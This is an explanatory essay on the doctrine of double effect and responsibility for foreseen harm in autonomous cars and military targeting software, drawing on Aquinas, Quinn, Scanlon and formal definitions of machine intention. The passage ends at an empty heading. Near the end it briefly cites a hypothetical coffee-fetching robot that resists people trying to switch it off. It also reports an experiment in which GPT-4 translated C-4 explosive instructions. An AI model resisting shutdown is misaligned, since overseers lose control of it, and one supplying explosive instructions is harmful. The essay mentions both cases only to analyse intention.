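# Responsibility for foreseen but unintended harm in autonomous decision systems

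## What is the doctrine of double effect, and why is it applied to machines?

The doctrine of double effect is the view that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed it from a thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence. Doctors, judges and military officers have since used it in arguments about pain relief for the dying and the bombing of towns. More recently, people have applied it to self-driving cars and software that helps to choose military targets.

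In San Francisco, a driverless Waymo taxi came up behind a crowd of people riding scooters and a unicycle. According to the company's explanation, reported in Government Technology, the car's system detected a risk that someone in the crowd had fallen, so the car moved into the opposing lane, which was clear at that moment, to get around them. It then stayed there to avoid cutting the riders off, and passed four oncoming vehicles. heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* reported that the car spent 30 seconds on the wrong side of the road. The maneuver to avoid injuring a rider created a risk of injuring someone in a collision with oncoming traffic.

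Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket store beside a block of flats. Software has found the store in satellite images, the commander's staff estimate that the blast will kill four residents, and the commander orders the strike. The case is invented, but Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported that AI tools flagged potential targets for American commanders in the war with Iran, sifting the data far faster than people could.

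The taxi is an autonomous system, a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The targeting software is a decision aid, which proposes, ranks or assesses options for a person who makes the decision. "Autonomous" here refers only to how a machine operates. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), autonomy is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, so a car can drive itself without being capable of bearing responsibility for a collision. The boundary between the two kinds of system may shift. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told senators in 2026 that humans make the lethal decisions. But revised American targeting guidance describes a possible move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them under human supervision, according to haqqin.az's *У Пентагона новая доктрина*, which relies on a Bloomberg report.

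The doctrine seems to fit autonomous decision systems because their makers can foresee harm well in advance. A driver who swerves has a fraction of a second to think, but a company that writes the rule for swerving has months to estimate how often it will end badly. The company can then release the car anyway, without wanting anyone hurt. There is also a legal reason to apply the doctrine. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that manufacturers whose machines cause harm intentionally should meet a higher standard than those whose machines cause it negligently or by accident. It also concedes that machine-learning systems contain no explicit intentions to inspect, though applying the standard would require establishing what a machine was aiming at.

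### Aquinas and the four conditions

Augustine had taught that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Thomas Aquinas was more lenient in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. "Nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended," he wrote. Self-defence may both save the defender and kill the attacker. He held that acts take their moral character from what the agent intends, so a defender who intends only to stay alive does nothing unlawful, even if the attacker dies, provided he uses no more violence than the defence needs. A private person may not intend to kill, though soldiers and officers of the law may if they act for the public good and not from private hatred.

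Scholars have long disputed whether this passage already contains the modern doctrine. The answer depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he meant only aiming at the final goal of an action, then his defender could deliberately kill as a means to survival, which the modern doctrine forbids. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan argued against that reading in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). He pointed out that Aquinas lets public officials "intend" a death for the sake of the common good. Such a death is a means, so the word must cover means as well as final goals. Černý notes that some authors still deny that the passage is the first statement of the doctrine.

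Mangan also gave the formulation that later writers usually quote, under which a person may perform an act that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions all hold.

1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral. Destroying enemy weapons in a legitimate war passes. An act that is wrong in itself fails here, whatever good might come of it.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one. The commander wants the rockets gone and would be relieved to learn that the flats were empty.
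3. The bad effect is not what brings about the good effect. The explosion destroys the rockets, and the residents' deaths contribute nothing to that.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. A store of rockets about to hit a city might supply one, and a single broken launcher would not.

The last condition is proportionality, and how to measure it is a large problem of its own. Mangan called the conditions a guide to prudent judgment, not a "mathematical formula", and added that trained moralists often reached opposite conclusions about identical cases.

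One of his examples comes from the First Book of Maccabees. Eleazar got underneath the elephant he believed was carrying the enemy king and stabbed it, knowing it would fall on him. He meant to kill the king, and his own death was a foreseen side effect because it did nothing to achieve that aim.

### Accepting a cost to reduce the harm

An agent with respectable aims can meet the four conditions surprisingly easily. The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) illustrated this in *Just and Unjust Wars* with a memoir of the First World War. Frank Richards, a British soldier, had to clear cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. Germans were hiding in some of the cellars and French families in others, so he shouted a warning first. At one cellar he shouted twice and heard nothing, because the family inside was too frightened to answer. He was about to pull the pin when a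 young woman from the family came up the steps.

The warning was dangerous, because any Germans below could have come out firing. Yet Richards could have skipped it and still met all four conditions. Clearing the cellars was a legitimate act of war, the deaths of civilians would have served no purpose of his, and over many cellars the gain in speed and safety would probably have balanced the losses. Walzer thought Richards did only what we expect of a decent soldier, and concluded that the conditions were too weak. He rewrote the condition about intention so that the agent must aim only at the acceptable effect and must also try to minimise the harm, "accepting costs to himself".

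Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, describes the change as a move from not intending harm to intending not to harm. A soldier can meet the weaker demand just by narrowing his attention to the military target and then doing exactly what he was going to do anyway. The stronger demand requires him to take precautions, which are harder to fake.

It is less clear how much risk the agent must accept. In one of Walzer's examples, Free French pilots bombing factories in their own occupied country flew very low, at greater danger to themselves, to hit fewer of the people living nearby. In another, the Allies in 1943 sent commandos instead of bombers against a heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, which mattered to the German atomic programme. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without loss. When American aircraft bombed the repaired plant later in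 the war, they killed twenty-two Norwegian civilians. Walzer placed the limit roughly where further risk would doom the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated. According to McMahan, the dominant view in the just war tradition is that combatants must up to some point accept the greater risk themselves, though its adherents disagree about where that point lies.

A drone has no life to risk, so if Walzer's requirement extends to machines, the burden has to fall on someone or something else. An operation might be slowed, a target abandoned, a taxi ride lengthened, or a passenger exposed to some extra danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* allows for this, since it describes Walzer's agents as accepting additional risk or giving up some benefit.

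### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

In its traditional Catholic form, the doctrine absolutely prohibits killing an innocent person as a means, however many lives the killing would save. A secular version drops the absolute ban but still holds that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means. To use invented numbers, saving five people might justify one death as a side effect, while one death as a means might require saving five hundred. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended a view of this type, though he drew the line a little differently, based on whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in order to further a purpose.

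Two pairs of cases have done the most to persuade people that the distinction matters. In the first pair, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight, and a tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Even if both kill the same number and are equally certain of it beforehand, most people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly. The doctrine's explanation is that only the terror bomber's plan depends on the civilians' deaths.

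The other pair involves a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the first version, a bystander can turn a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. One person dies and five live either way, but many people accept turning the switch and reject the push. Here too the plans differ, because the five are still saved if the person on the side track jumps clear, but not if the person about to be pushed does.

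The case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which imagines the driver of a runaway tram. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the versions with the bystander and the push. Neither philosopher straightforwardly supports the doctrine. Foot came to think that a different distinction explained her examples better, and Thomson eventually argued that the bystander should leave the switch alone. Whether the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm deserves the weight it is given in these cases is a separate question.

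### Permissibility, responsibility and liability

Under the doctrine, unintended harm can still be wrong, and people can still be responsible for it. A common misreading is that the doctrine permits any harm that was unintended, or that nobody has to answer for such harm. Foot gives the example of merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous, killing people. The merchants do not intend these deaths, but they are still murderers, because making a living is not nearly a good enough reason to cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about medicine. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain.

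It can be right to intend harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life acts well, even though the surgeon intends a serious injury as a means.

Even a permissible harm leaves further questions open. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi with no safety driver hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Nobody suggests that the car or the company intended to hit the child, but the federal road-safety regulator still opened an investigation, as Thubron reported in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*.

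Such a case raises three questions. The first is whether it was permissible to drive that way past a school at drop-off time. The second is who, if anyone, is morally responsible for the injury, meaning properly answerable and possibly blameworthy for it. The third is who is liable, meaning who must compensate the child. Waymo's comparison with a human driver, if the model is sound, bears on the first question. It does not establish who, if anyone, should answer for the injury, and a legislature could make the company pay the medical bills even if the driving was faultless.

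The doctrine addresses whether an act is permissible, though writers do not always limit it to that question. Luban, for example, introduces it as a doctrine that partly or wholly exonerates agents from blame. Permissibility and blame are different questions, because someone who acts on a false but reasonable belief may do the wrong thing and deserve no blame. Several parties can also share responsibility for a harm. Walzer says that if the French pilots had flown high and killed more of their countrymen, they would have shared responsibility for the extra deaths with the Germans who had forced French workers into the war economy.

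Aquinas holds in the *Summa* that a cleric who kills an attacker in self-defence commits no sin but still becomes "irregular", which in church law bars him from clerical office. In the next article, on killing by chance, he says that a man engaged in a lawful activity is not guilty of a death he causes if he takes due care. If he neglects due care, he is guilty, even though he never meant to hurt anyone.

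Modern criminal law grades fault more finely. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four grades. Applied to a harmful result, they are:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
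- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not.

The commander who is almost certain that four people will die has knowledge but not purpose. Lacking purpose is not a defence by itself, because purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough under the code when a statute does not specify the level of fault. The commander therefore needs a justification, and the doctrine of double effect is one attempt to define when there is one.

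The doctrine does not usually cover negligence, because a negligent person does not foresee the harm. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a collision in Mountain View, California, in which a human test driver took control when a car on the left moved abruptly towards the vehicle's lane. The driver moved right and injured a motorcyclist whom the driver had not seen. The driver did not foresee the injury, but it may have been foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the driver's place would have expected it. In that case, the fault to consider is negligence. By contrast, a company that knows from its own records how often its cars hit someone while changing lanes does foresee the harm, at least as a rate.

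## Why should it matter whether a harm is intended or only foreseen?

If a raid on a munitions factory and a terror raid kill the same number of civilians with the same certainty, the victims suffer the same loss, and the death toll cannot make one raid harder to justify than the other. A defender of the doctrine of double effect therefore needs to identify another difference. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that the difference is the part the victims play in the agent's plan.

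### Having a use for the victims

Quinn distinguished two ways of causing harm. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will further the agent's purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. In indirect agency, the agent either has no such use for the victims or has a use for them that contributes nothing to the harm. Terror bombing is direct agency because the bomber needs civilians to be where the bombs fall, while tactical bombing is indirect because it would serve the bomber's purpose equally well if the town were empty.

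The same contrast appears in medicine. Suppose doctors lack the resources to treat everyone who has a new and deadly disease. They might treat only the patients who are easiest to cure, because that saves the most lives, and let the others die. Or they might leave the patients who are harder to cure untreated to learn more about the disease. The same patients could die under either policy, but only the doctors running an experiment use those patients to achieve their goal.

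*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) explains that Quinn's reason for caring about this distinction was broadly Kantian. He held that people have rights over their lives, bodies and freedom, and that if serving someone's goal requires them to lose one of these, they should do so only voluntarily. An agent who harms them by direct agency treats them "as if they were then and there for his purposes". The tactical bomber may care far too little about the people near the factory, but he does not presume that they are available to him. Quinn concluded that direct agency takes more to justify, not that it is always wrong.

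The two bombers would also behave differently if they had more options. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that the tactical bomber will pick an hour when fewer civilians are nearby, and a more accurate bomb if he has one. The terror bomber plans for civilians to die. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this made little difference, because the tactical bomber also uses all his ingenuity to follow a path he knows will lead to the deaths. When no better hour or bomb is available, the two men may fly the same route and drop the same load, and Moschella's contrast is then only about what each would have done in other circumstances.

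### The problem of closeness

Quinn's definition never mentions intending harm, which is odd for a version of a doctrine about intended harm. He worded it that way to avoid a difficulty that Bennett had raised about the terror bomber. It goes like this:

1. An agent intends as a means only what the plan needs in order to work. That is why the deaths near the factory count as a side effect of the tactical bomber's raid.
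2. The terror bomber's plan needs the enemy government to believe, until it surrenders, that the civilians are dead.
3. The plan does not need them to be dead. If they miraculously came back to life after the surrender, the bomber would still have got everything he wanted.
4. So the terror bomber does not intend the deaths either. He merely expects them, as the tactical bomber does.

McMahan (1994) argues in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that hardly any goal strictly requires that someone be dead or injured, so agents could narrow their intentions until the doctrine condemned almost nothing.

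In 1967 Foot showed how hard it can be to separate intended harm from foreseen harm. She imagined cave explorers trapped by rising flood water, with a fat man stuck in the only way out and a stick of dynamite to hand. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". The natural answer is that blowing a man to pieces is so close to killing him that anyone who intends the first intends the second. But Foot also asked how defenders of the doctrine of double effect would measure closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. Ordinary usage is not much help, because people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

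A broad standard of closeness creates its own problem in cases of self-defence. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that this person intends to stop the attacker, not to kill him. But burning the attacker to death is about as close to stopping him as killing civilians is to making them look dead. If closeness makes the terror bomber's killings intentional, it probably makes the killing in self-defence intentional too.

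Quinn's definition does not require us to settle whether the terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths. It is enough that he intends his bombs to hit them, because this involves them in his plan, serves his purpose, and kills them.

Quinn applied the same reasoning to a harder case, which he credited to David Lewis. A bomber knows that the enemy's leaders are watching from far away and will believe the city has been destroyed as soon as they see the explosion, an instant before anyone below dies. The bomber's plan requires no physical effect on the civilians, but Quinn replied that it still involves them because it requires bombs to explode over their heads. In a variant by Fischer and colleagues, the aircraft's final approach creates an optical illusion that convinces the leaders, and an automated process then irreversibly drops the bombs. Involving the civilians no longer serves the plan,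 so Quinn would apparently have to call this indirect agency, yet killing them seems no easier to justify than before.

### What Quinn's repair costs

McMahan calls Quinn's proposal the most promising version of the doctrine in the literature, but shows that it covers too many cases. In one example, a man asks his wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. The nephew involved him in something for a purpose and he died as a result, so this looks like harmful direct agency on Quinn's definition. So does summoning someone for jury duty, which restricts that person's liberty.

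To avoid this problem, Quinn limited his principle to acts that would violate somebody's rights whatever the intention behind them, which excludes a summons or a request to close a car window. Unfortunately, the restriction also excludes the act of a nephew who wants his inheritance and sends his uncle into a storm hoping that lightning will kill him. The nephew makes the same kind of harmless-sounding request, and the uncle has no right not to hear it.

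In McMahan's own version, an agent engages in potentially harmful direct agency if he intends some effect on a person and either that effect is itself bad for the person or he believes it will be enough to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. The greedy nephew meets this definition because he intends to expose his uncle to a risk of death, but the innocent nephew does not, since he intends only a trip to the car and thinks the danger negligible. McMahan adds that the usual objection to direct agency does not apply when, for example, the victim consents, is a guilty attacker, or has a duty to accept the harm, as jurors do.

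An example from Shelly Kagan shows why consent must also be considered. A soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of the doctrine have long treated this as heroism rather than suicide, arguing that he foresees his death without intending it. If somebody shoved him onto the grenade instead, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm to him as a means of saving the others. But the soldier's body shields the others in the same way in both cases, so if the shove is direct agency, the leap is too. Quinn's definition can then help explain what is wrong with the shove, but it no longer explains why the leap is admirable. The obvious explanation is that the soldier chose it for himself.

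Moschella instead keeps the narrow account of intention. She holds that the leaping soldier intends only to absorb the shrapnel, and that his death is a side effect. By the same reasoning, someone who shoves him intends only that he absorb the shrapnel. Moschella could still condemn the shove, because she thinks it wrong to unfairly accept harm to other people, even as a side effect. She gives the same explanation of why it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley. But she then has to give up the idea that the doctrine's best-known pair of cases depends on a difference in intention.

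Fischer and colleagues object to Quinn's Kantian rationale as well as to his definition. In their example, a bomb is in a library beside some very valuable books. To save the books, we could ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to fetch the box containing it, expecting it to kill her once she has carried it clear of the books. Or we could carry the bomb across the room ourselves, leave it on the table where she is working, and run. Only the first option uses Mary, but the second shows her no more respect. They conclude that agents can fail to respect their victims in both of the categories Quinn distinguishes, so respect cannot be the difference between them.

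This example is less damaging than it looks. No collection of books is worth Mary's life, so neither act comes close to being justified. A principle about how much justification each act needs would lead us to judge the two acts differently only where the good at stake is nearly large enough to justify the harm, as it might be in wartime or in an overstretched hospital. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless thought the distinction worth keeping, and in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) they used it to build a secular version of the doctrine with a new rationale.

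### Should the pilot look inward?

Thomson thought the search for the right account of intention was a mistake. In Thomson (1991), *Self-Defense*, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. She argued that it would be very strange to reply that he may if he would be aiming at the target, but not if he would be aiming at the children. In her view, the pilot should look at the target, the hospital and the state of the war rather than examine his own mind.

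T. M. Scanlon agreed, and tried to explain why so many people have thought otherwise. In Scanlon and Dancy, *Intention and Permissibility*, he argues that we use moral principles both to decide what to do and to appraise decisions. When deciding, we use a principle to find out which considerations count for or against an act. When appraising, we use it to ask whether the agent gave those considerations their proper weight. If a man breaks a promise to make money, we may fairly criticise his thinking for putting profit first, but the act was wrong because he had promised.

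On Scanlon's account of the two bombers, people may use deadly force in war only for a military objective, with enough care to limit civilian casualties, and in proportion to what the objective is worth. Destroying a munitions plant is such an objective. The terror raid is impermissible, whatever the pilot is thinking, because killing civilians to demoralise a country is not a military objective and so does not adequately justify the raid. A raid on the plant that would also demoralise the public is permissible if and only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

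Scanlon's hospital cases are harder to explain without mentioning intention. A doctor withholds a scarce drug from one patient because the same quantity will save five others, and everyone accepts this. Another doctor withholds the drug from a similar patient so that the patient will die soon and his organs can save five people who need transplants. Everyone Scanlon had asked rejected this. Both doctors withhold the drug from one patient and save five other people, so their intentions seem to make the difference.

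Scanlon answers that the duty to treat a patient has exceptions, which depend on what other people can claim. Other sick people can claim a share of the medicine, but they have no comparable claim to the patient's body, so their need for his organs does not justify an exception. The second doctor's intention shows that he has misunderstood his duty, but the act would be wrong because it breaches that duty.

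Scanlon did allow that intentions can matter indirectly. If you are telling a friend your election strategy and she means to run against you, it is wrong of her to let you go on, because you are relying on a false assumption about her plans. In the same paper he left open whether an intention can make an act wrong in other cases. The publisher's summary of Scanlon (2008), *Moral Dimensions*, lists "the illusory appeal of double effect" among the book's topics.

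### How defenders reply

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, denies that applying the doctrine requires people to examine their own intentions. A conscientious pilot usually decides what he intends after finding out what is permissible. A terror bomber who asks for advice already has a reason for dropping his bombs, and he may want to know whether he can act on it. Thomson herself agrees that spreading terror cannot justify killing children, so it is not so strange to tell him that he may not drop the bombs for that reason.

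This reply has to account for cases where someone acting on a bad intention would do some good. In one of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants to hasten his sick wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her. McMahan answers that Alfred may give it to her, but not in order to kill her. If the medicine is so expensive that Alfred has no duty to part with it, McMahan thinks bystanders who know the truth should encourage him to go ahead. Similarly, he thinks a commander with a justified mission may send the only competent pilot, even though the pilot would be acting impermissibly by flying it purely to kill the children next door.

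These verdicts are consistent, but they imply that the impermissibility of what Alfred and the pilot do gives other people little reason to stop them.

Scanlon also objects that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. If Alfred cannot choose a better motive, telling him to act from one is pointless. McMahan replies with the case of someone who could easily save a stranger's life but does not see the stranger's need as a reason to do anything. We think that this person should have deliberated better, not that he may let the stranger die, and McMahan says the same of the terror bomber.

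Moschella raises a different objection. Scanlon's rules of war allow attacks on munitions plants but forbid attacks on civilians, even when killing civilians would end the war sooner. She argues that unless Scanlon can explain why the rules take this form without appealing to intention, he has assumed what he needed to prove.

His treatment of the transplant case suggests a possible explanation. The benefit others would get from a person's death does not entitle them to cause it. This seems very close to Quinn's claim that people are not simply available for our purposes. If so, the dispute is narrower than it first appears, because both philosophers object to profiting from the victim in this way. They disagree about whether the objection applies to the agent's plan or to the justification someone might offer for the act.

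Moschella bases her own explanation on natural law theory, which holds that it is always wrong to intend damage to a basic human good such as life. On her view, a victim's consent does not make intended damage permissible, and nobody may intend to kill even a murderous attacker. She believes that people who like the doctrine but reject natural law should reconsider either the doctrine or their rejection of natural law. Quinn and McMahan both tried to show that one can accept the doctrine without accepting natural law.

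### The looping trolley and triple effect

Thomson also devised a trolley case that challenges the doctrine in a different way. In this case, the side track loops back to the main line, so a diverted trolley will reach the five people from behind unless it hits the one person on the loop and stops. Thomson thought that a bit of extra track could not make a major moral difference, so if the bystander may turn the switch in the ordinary case, she may turn it here. But here the five survive only because the trolley hits the one, which seems to make the collision a means of saving them.

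Frances Kamm responded with the doctrine of triple effect. It adds a third kind of effect to those an agent intends and those she merely foresees. The agent acts because she expects this effect, but not in order to produce it. In Kamm's example, a woman wants to give a party for fun but would not give it if she had to clean up alone. She gives the party because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help clean up, but she does not give it in order to make them feel indebted.

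Kamm describes the looping trolley in the same terms. The bystander turns the switch to get the trolley away from the five people in front of it. This creates a new danger, because the trolley will come round behind them. She is willing to turn it only because its collision with the one person on the loop will remove that danger. The collision is a condition of her acting, not her aim. Kamm holds that acting because a harm will occur can be permissible even where aiming at that harm would be wrong.

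McMahan has never shared Thomson's intuition about the looping case. He imagines that the bystander, after turning the switch, discovers that she can free the person on the loop before the trolley arrives. He thinks she must free him, although the five will then die, because refusing would be much like placing him on the track. If she must free him whenever she can, McMahan finds it hard to believe that she was allowed to send the trolley at him. For anyone who agrees with McMahan, the case gives no reason to add a third category.

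### One principle or many?

Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre suspect that the doctrine's examples have much less in common than its defenders suppose. McIntyre's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject sets out their objection. The requirement of a proportionate reason is vague, and once someone states exactly why it is acceptable to cause a certain kind of harm in a certain setting, that more specific principle is enough to justify the harm without the doctrine.

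Defenders of the doctrine say that a surgeon performing a risky operation foresees the patient's possible death without intending it. That is true, but the surgeon does intend to expose the patient to a risk of death, because the operation is the means of escaping a greater risk. The operation is justified because it improves the patient's chances. A parent who throws a child from a burning building has the same kind of justification.

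War also has its own principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites rules of international humanitarian law that require attackers to take all feasible precautions and to give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out. Each side must also, as far as it can, move civilians under its control away from military targets. Philosophers' descriptions of the tactical bomber never mention a duty to warn, and Mangan's four conditions did not require Frank Richards to shout a warning into the cellars.

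This is a good argument against treating the doctrine as a complete test of permissibility. It is weaker against the claim that intention is one consideration among several. Someone could accept every rule about warnings and precautions and still think it takes more to justify using civilians than endangering them.

### What follows for machines

If Scanlon is right, an investigator can judge what a machine did without finding an intention. In the case of the Waymo taxi that crossed into the opposing lane to avoid a rider who might have fallen, the investigator would ask how likely it was that someone had fallen, how much danger the car created for oncoming traffic, and whether stopping would have been safer. The intentions of Waymo's engineers would still matter to anyone criticising how they made their decisions. If Davis and McIntyre are right, the main task is to state the duties that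 apply on that road, including what a vehicle owes to oncoming drivers who have not agreed to any extra risk.

If Quinn is right, the investigator also has to know whether the plan was supposed to work by involving the people it put at risk. The taxi's maneuver may have been wrong for other reasons, but it did not use the oncoming drivers. Their presence did not help the taxi get past the scooters, and an empty lane would have been better.

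Military software could produce recommendations that are harder to classify. Suppose a program advises shelling a village because the families who flee will block a road that enemy reinforcements need. The plan does not require any deaths, and the commander could honestly say that he would prefer that no one die. On a narrow account of intention, the deaths are side effects. But the plan depends on driving the villagers onto the road, and the shelling that drives them out also kills some of them. A commander who adopts the plan therefore engages in direct agency, as Quinn defines it. Scanlon could also condemn the attack by arguing that a blocked road does not justify shelling people who are not military targets.

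An officer would need different evidence to apply each philosopher's view. An officer following Scanlon could work from the facts about the village, the expected casualties and the military value of the road. An officer following Quinn would also need to know which of the predicted effects the plan relies on, and a list of predictions might not show that. Kamm's distinction makes this harder still, because an effect is not necessarily a means just because the program would not have recommended the attack without it. Quinn also defined direct agency as deliberately involving people for a purpose, so the officer would have to know whose purpose it was.

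## Can a machine intend a harm, and if not, whose intention counts?

If intention requires conscious experience or a grasp of right and wrong, then the program that recommends shelling the village probably intends nothing, and only the people around it can intend the harm. But several computer scientists have defined intention without mentioning consciousness. Their definitions refer to an agent's options, its predictions of what would follow from each, and its ranking of the results, all of which software can have.

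### Taking away the reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So Bob intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a foreseen side effect.

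Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already expressed a similar test in mathematics. The simplest case is one where the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. Let *a* be the action the agent took, *a′* an alternative, and *O* the outcome in question. Write *u*(*a*) for the value the agent places on everything that follows from *a*. Write *u*(*a′* | *O* as under *a*) for the value of taking *a′* instead while *O* somehow turns out just as it would have done under *a*. The agent intends to affect *O* if, for some alternative,

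*u*(*a*) ≤ *u*(*a′* | *O* as under *a*)

In words, once *O* is guaranteed, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the action it took. When the results are uncertain, expected values replace the values.

Bob would also leave the garage alone if the insurer were certain to refuse his claim, so in his case it doesn't matter whether we guarantee the outcome or rule it out. It does matter in Kamm's example of the party. The hostess would cancel if the guests were certain not to help with the cleaning, but she would still hold the party if the cleaning were certain to get done, because she wants the fun. The formula guarantees the outcome, so it correctly implies that she does not give the party in order to get help.

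An agent can have several reasons for one action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb under a lunch table to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and would have planted it to kill either one. If one death were guaranteed anyway, he would still have a reason to cause the other. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason for acting, with no unnecessary outcomes in the set. Both deaths are in Louis's set. Guaranteeing the money alone would remove Bob's reason for acting, so Alice's car is not in his set.

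The test also counts means as intended, as the doctrine of double effect requires. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot fetches coffee. The robot could skip grinding the beans or starting the espresso machine if somebody else had already done it, so the test counts each step as intended. Another step is resisting people who try to switch the robot off before the coffee arrives.

### Two cars and a dog

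Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagined two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one "has learned to like killing dogs" and intends to kill them whenever it can. They concluded that only the ordinary car's action complies with the doctrine.

The original example has no numbers for the cars, so the table uses invented ones to show how the formal definition tells the cars apart. The table also adds the option of stopping without hurting anyone, which the example lacks.

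| Option | Value to the ordinary car | Value to the dog-hitting car |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the person | −100 | −100 |
| Hit the dog | −5 | +5 |
| Stop harmlessly | 0 | 0 |

When the cars cannot stop, both hit the dog, and a witness could not tell them apart. When they can stop, the ordinary car does, because 0 is better than −5. The other car still hits the dog, because 5 is better than 0.

The definition gives different answers for the two cars even when neither can stop. If the person were certain to escape unhurt, steering towards the person would be worth 0 to either car. That is better than the ordinary car's −5 for hitting the dog, so sparing the person was its whole reason for hitting the dog. The dog-hitting car would still steer towards the dog, because hitting it is worth 5. It would make the same choice if only the dog were certain to be hit, because hitting the person as well would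 bring the total to −95. Steering towards the person becomes as good as steering towards the dog only if the person is certain to escape and the dog is certain to be hit. This car therefore intends both to spare the person and to hit the dog.

Someone who agrees with Scanlon could reply that hitting the dog was permissible for both cars, since a person's life was at stake. Even so, the engineers would want to know which car they had built, because one of them will keep hitting dogs on empty roads where it could have stopped.

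### Why the reward is not enough

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that an investigator cannot read a machine's intentions from its reward function, the formula that scores its results. Winning a million dollars has high utility for almost everyone, but most people do not intend to win it, because they think it is out of reach. An intention depends at least on what the agent values and on how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

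Intention also depends on what the agent believes it is doing. In an old philosophical example (discussed by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues), a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and he killed him, but he did not intend to kill him that way. Similarly, the dog-hitting car does not intend to hit a dog that its sensors have misidentified as a plastic bag.

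Govindarajulu and Bringsjord go further and claim that two systems could have the same utilities and options in the same situation, yet only one comply with the doctrine. This is harder to accept, because on the formal definition, two agents with identical values, beliefs and options have identical intentions. The natural way to describe a car that likes killing dogs is to give it different utilities, as the table does.

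Machine learning creates another problem, because a system may not pursue what its designers rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, an agent trained this way carried on to the end of the level and did not change course even with the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues concluded that the agent had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many different places did go after them.

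One way to test for intention without knowing a system's values is to change the situation so that an outcome is guaranteed and see whether the system behaves differently. Ward and colleagues proved that this test agrees with their main definition of intention if the system always makes the best choice after such a change, and keeps to its original choice only when that is strictly better than the alternative. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. The test is also very permissive. A thermostat would seem to pass, because it turns off the heating once the room is warm.

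Another difficulty appears in one of Ward and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

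### Decisions left to the modeller

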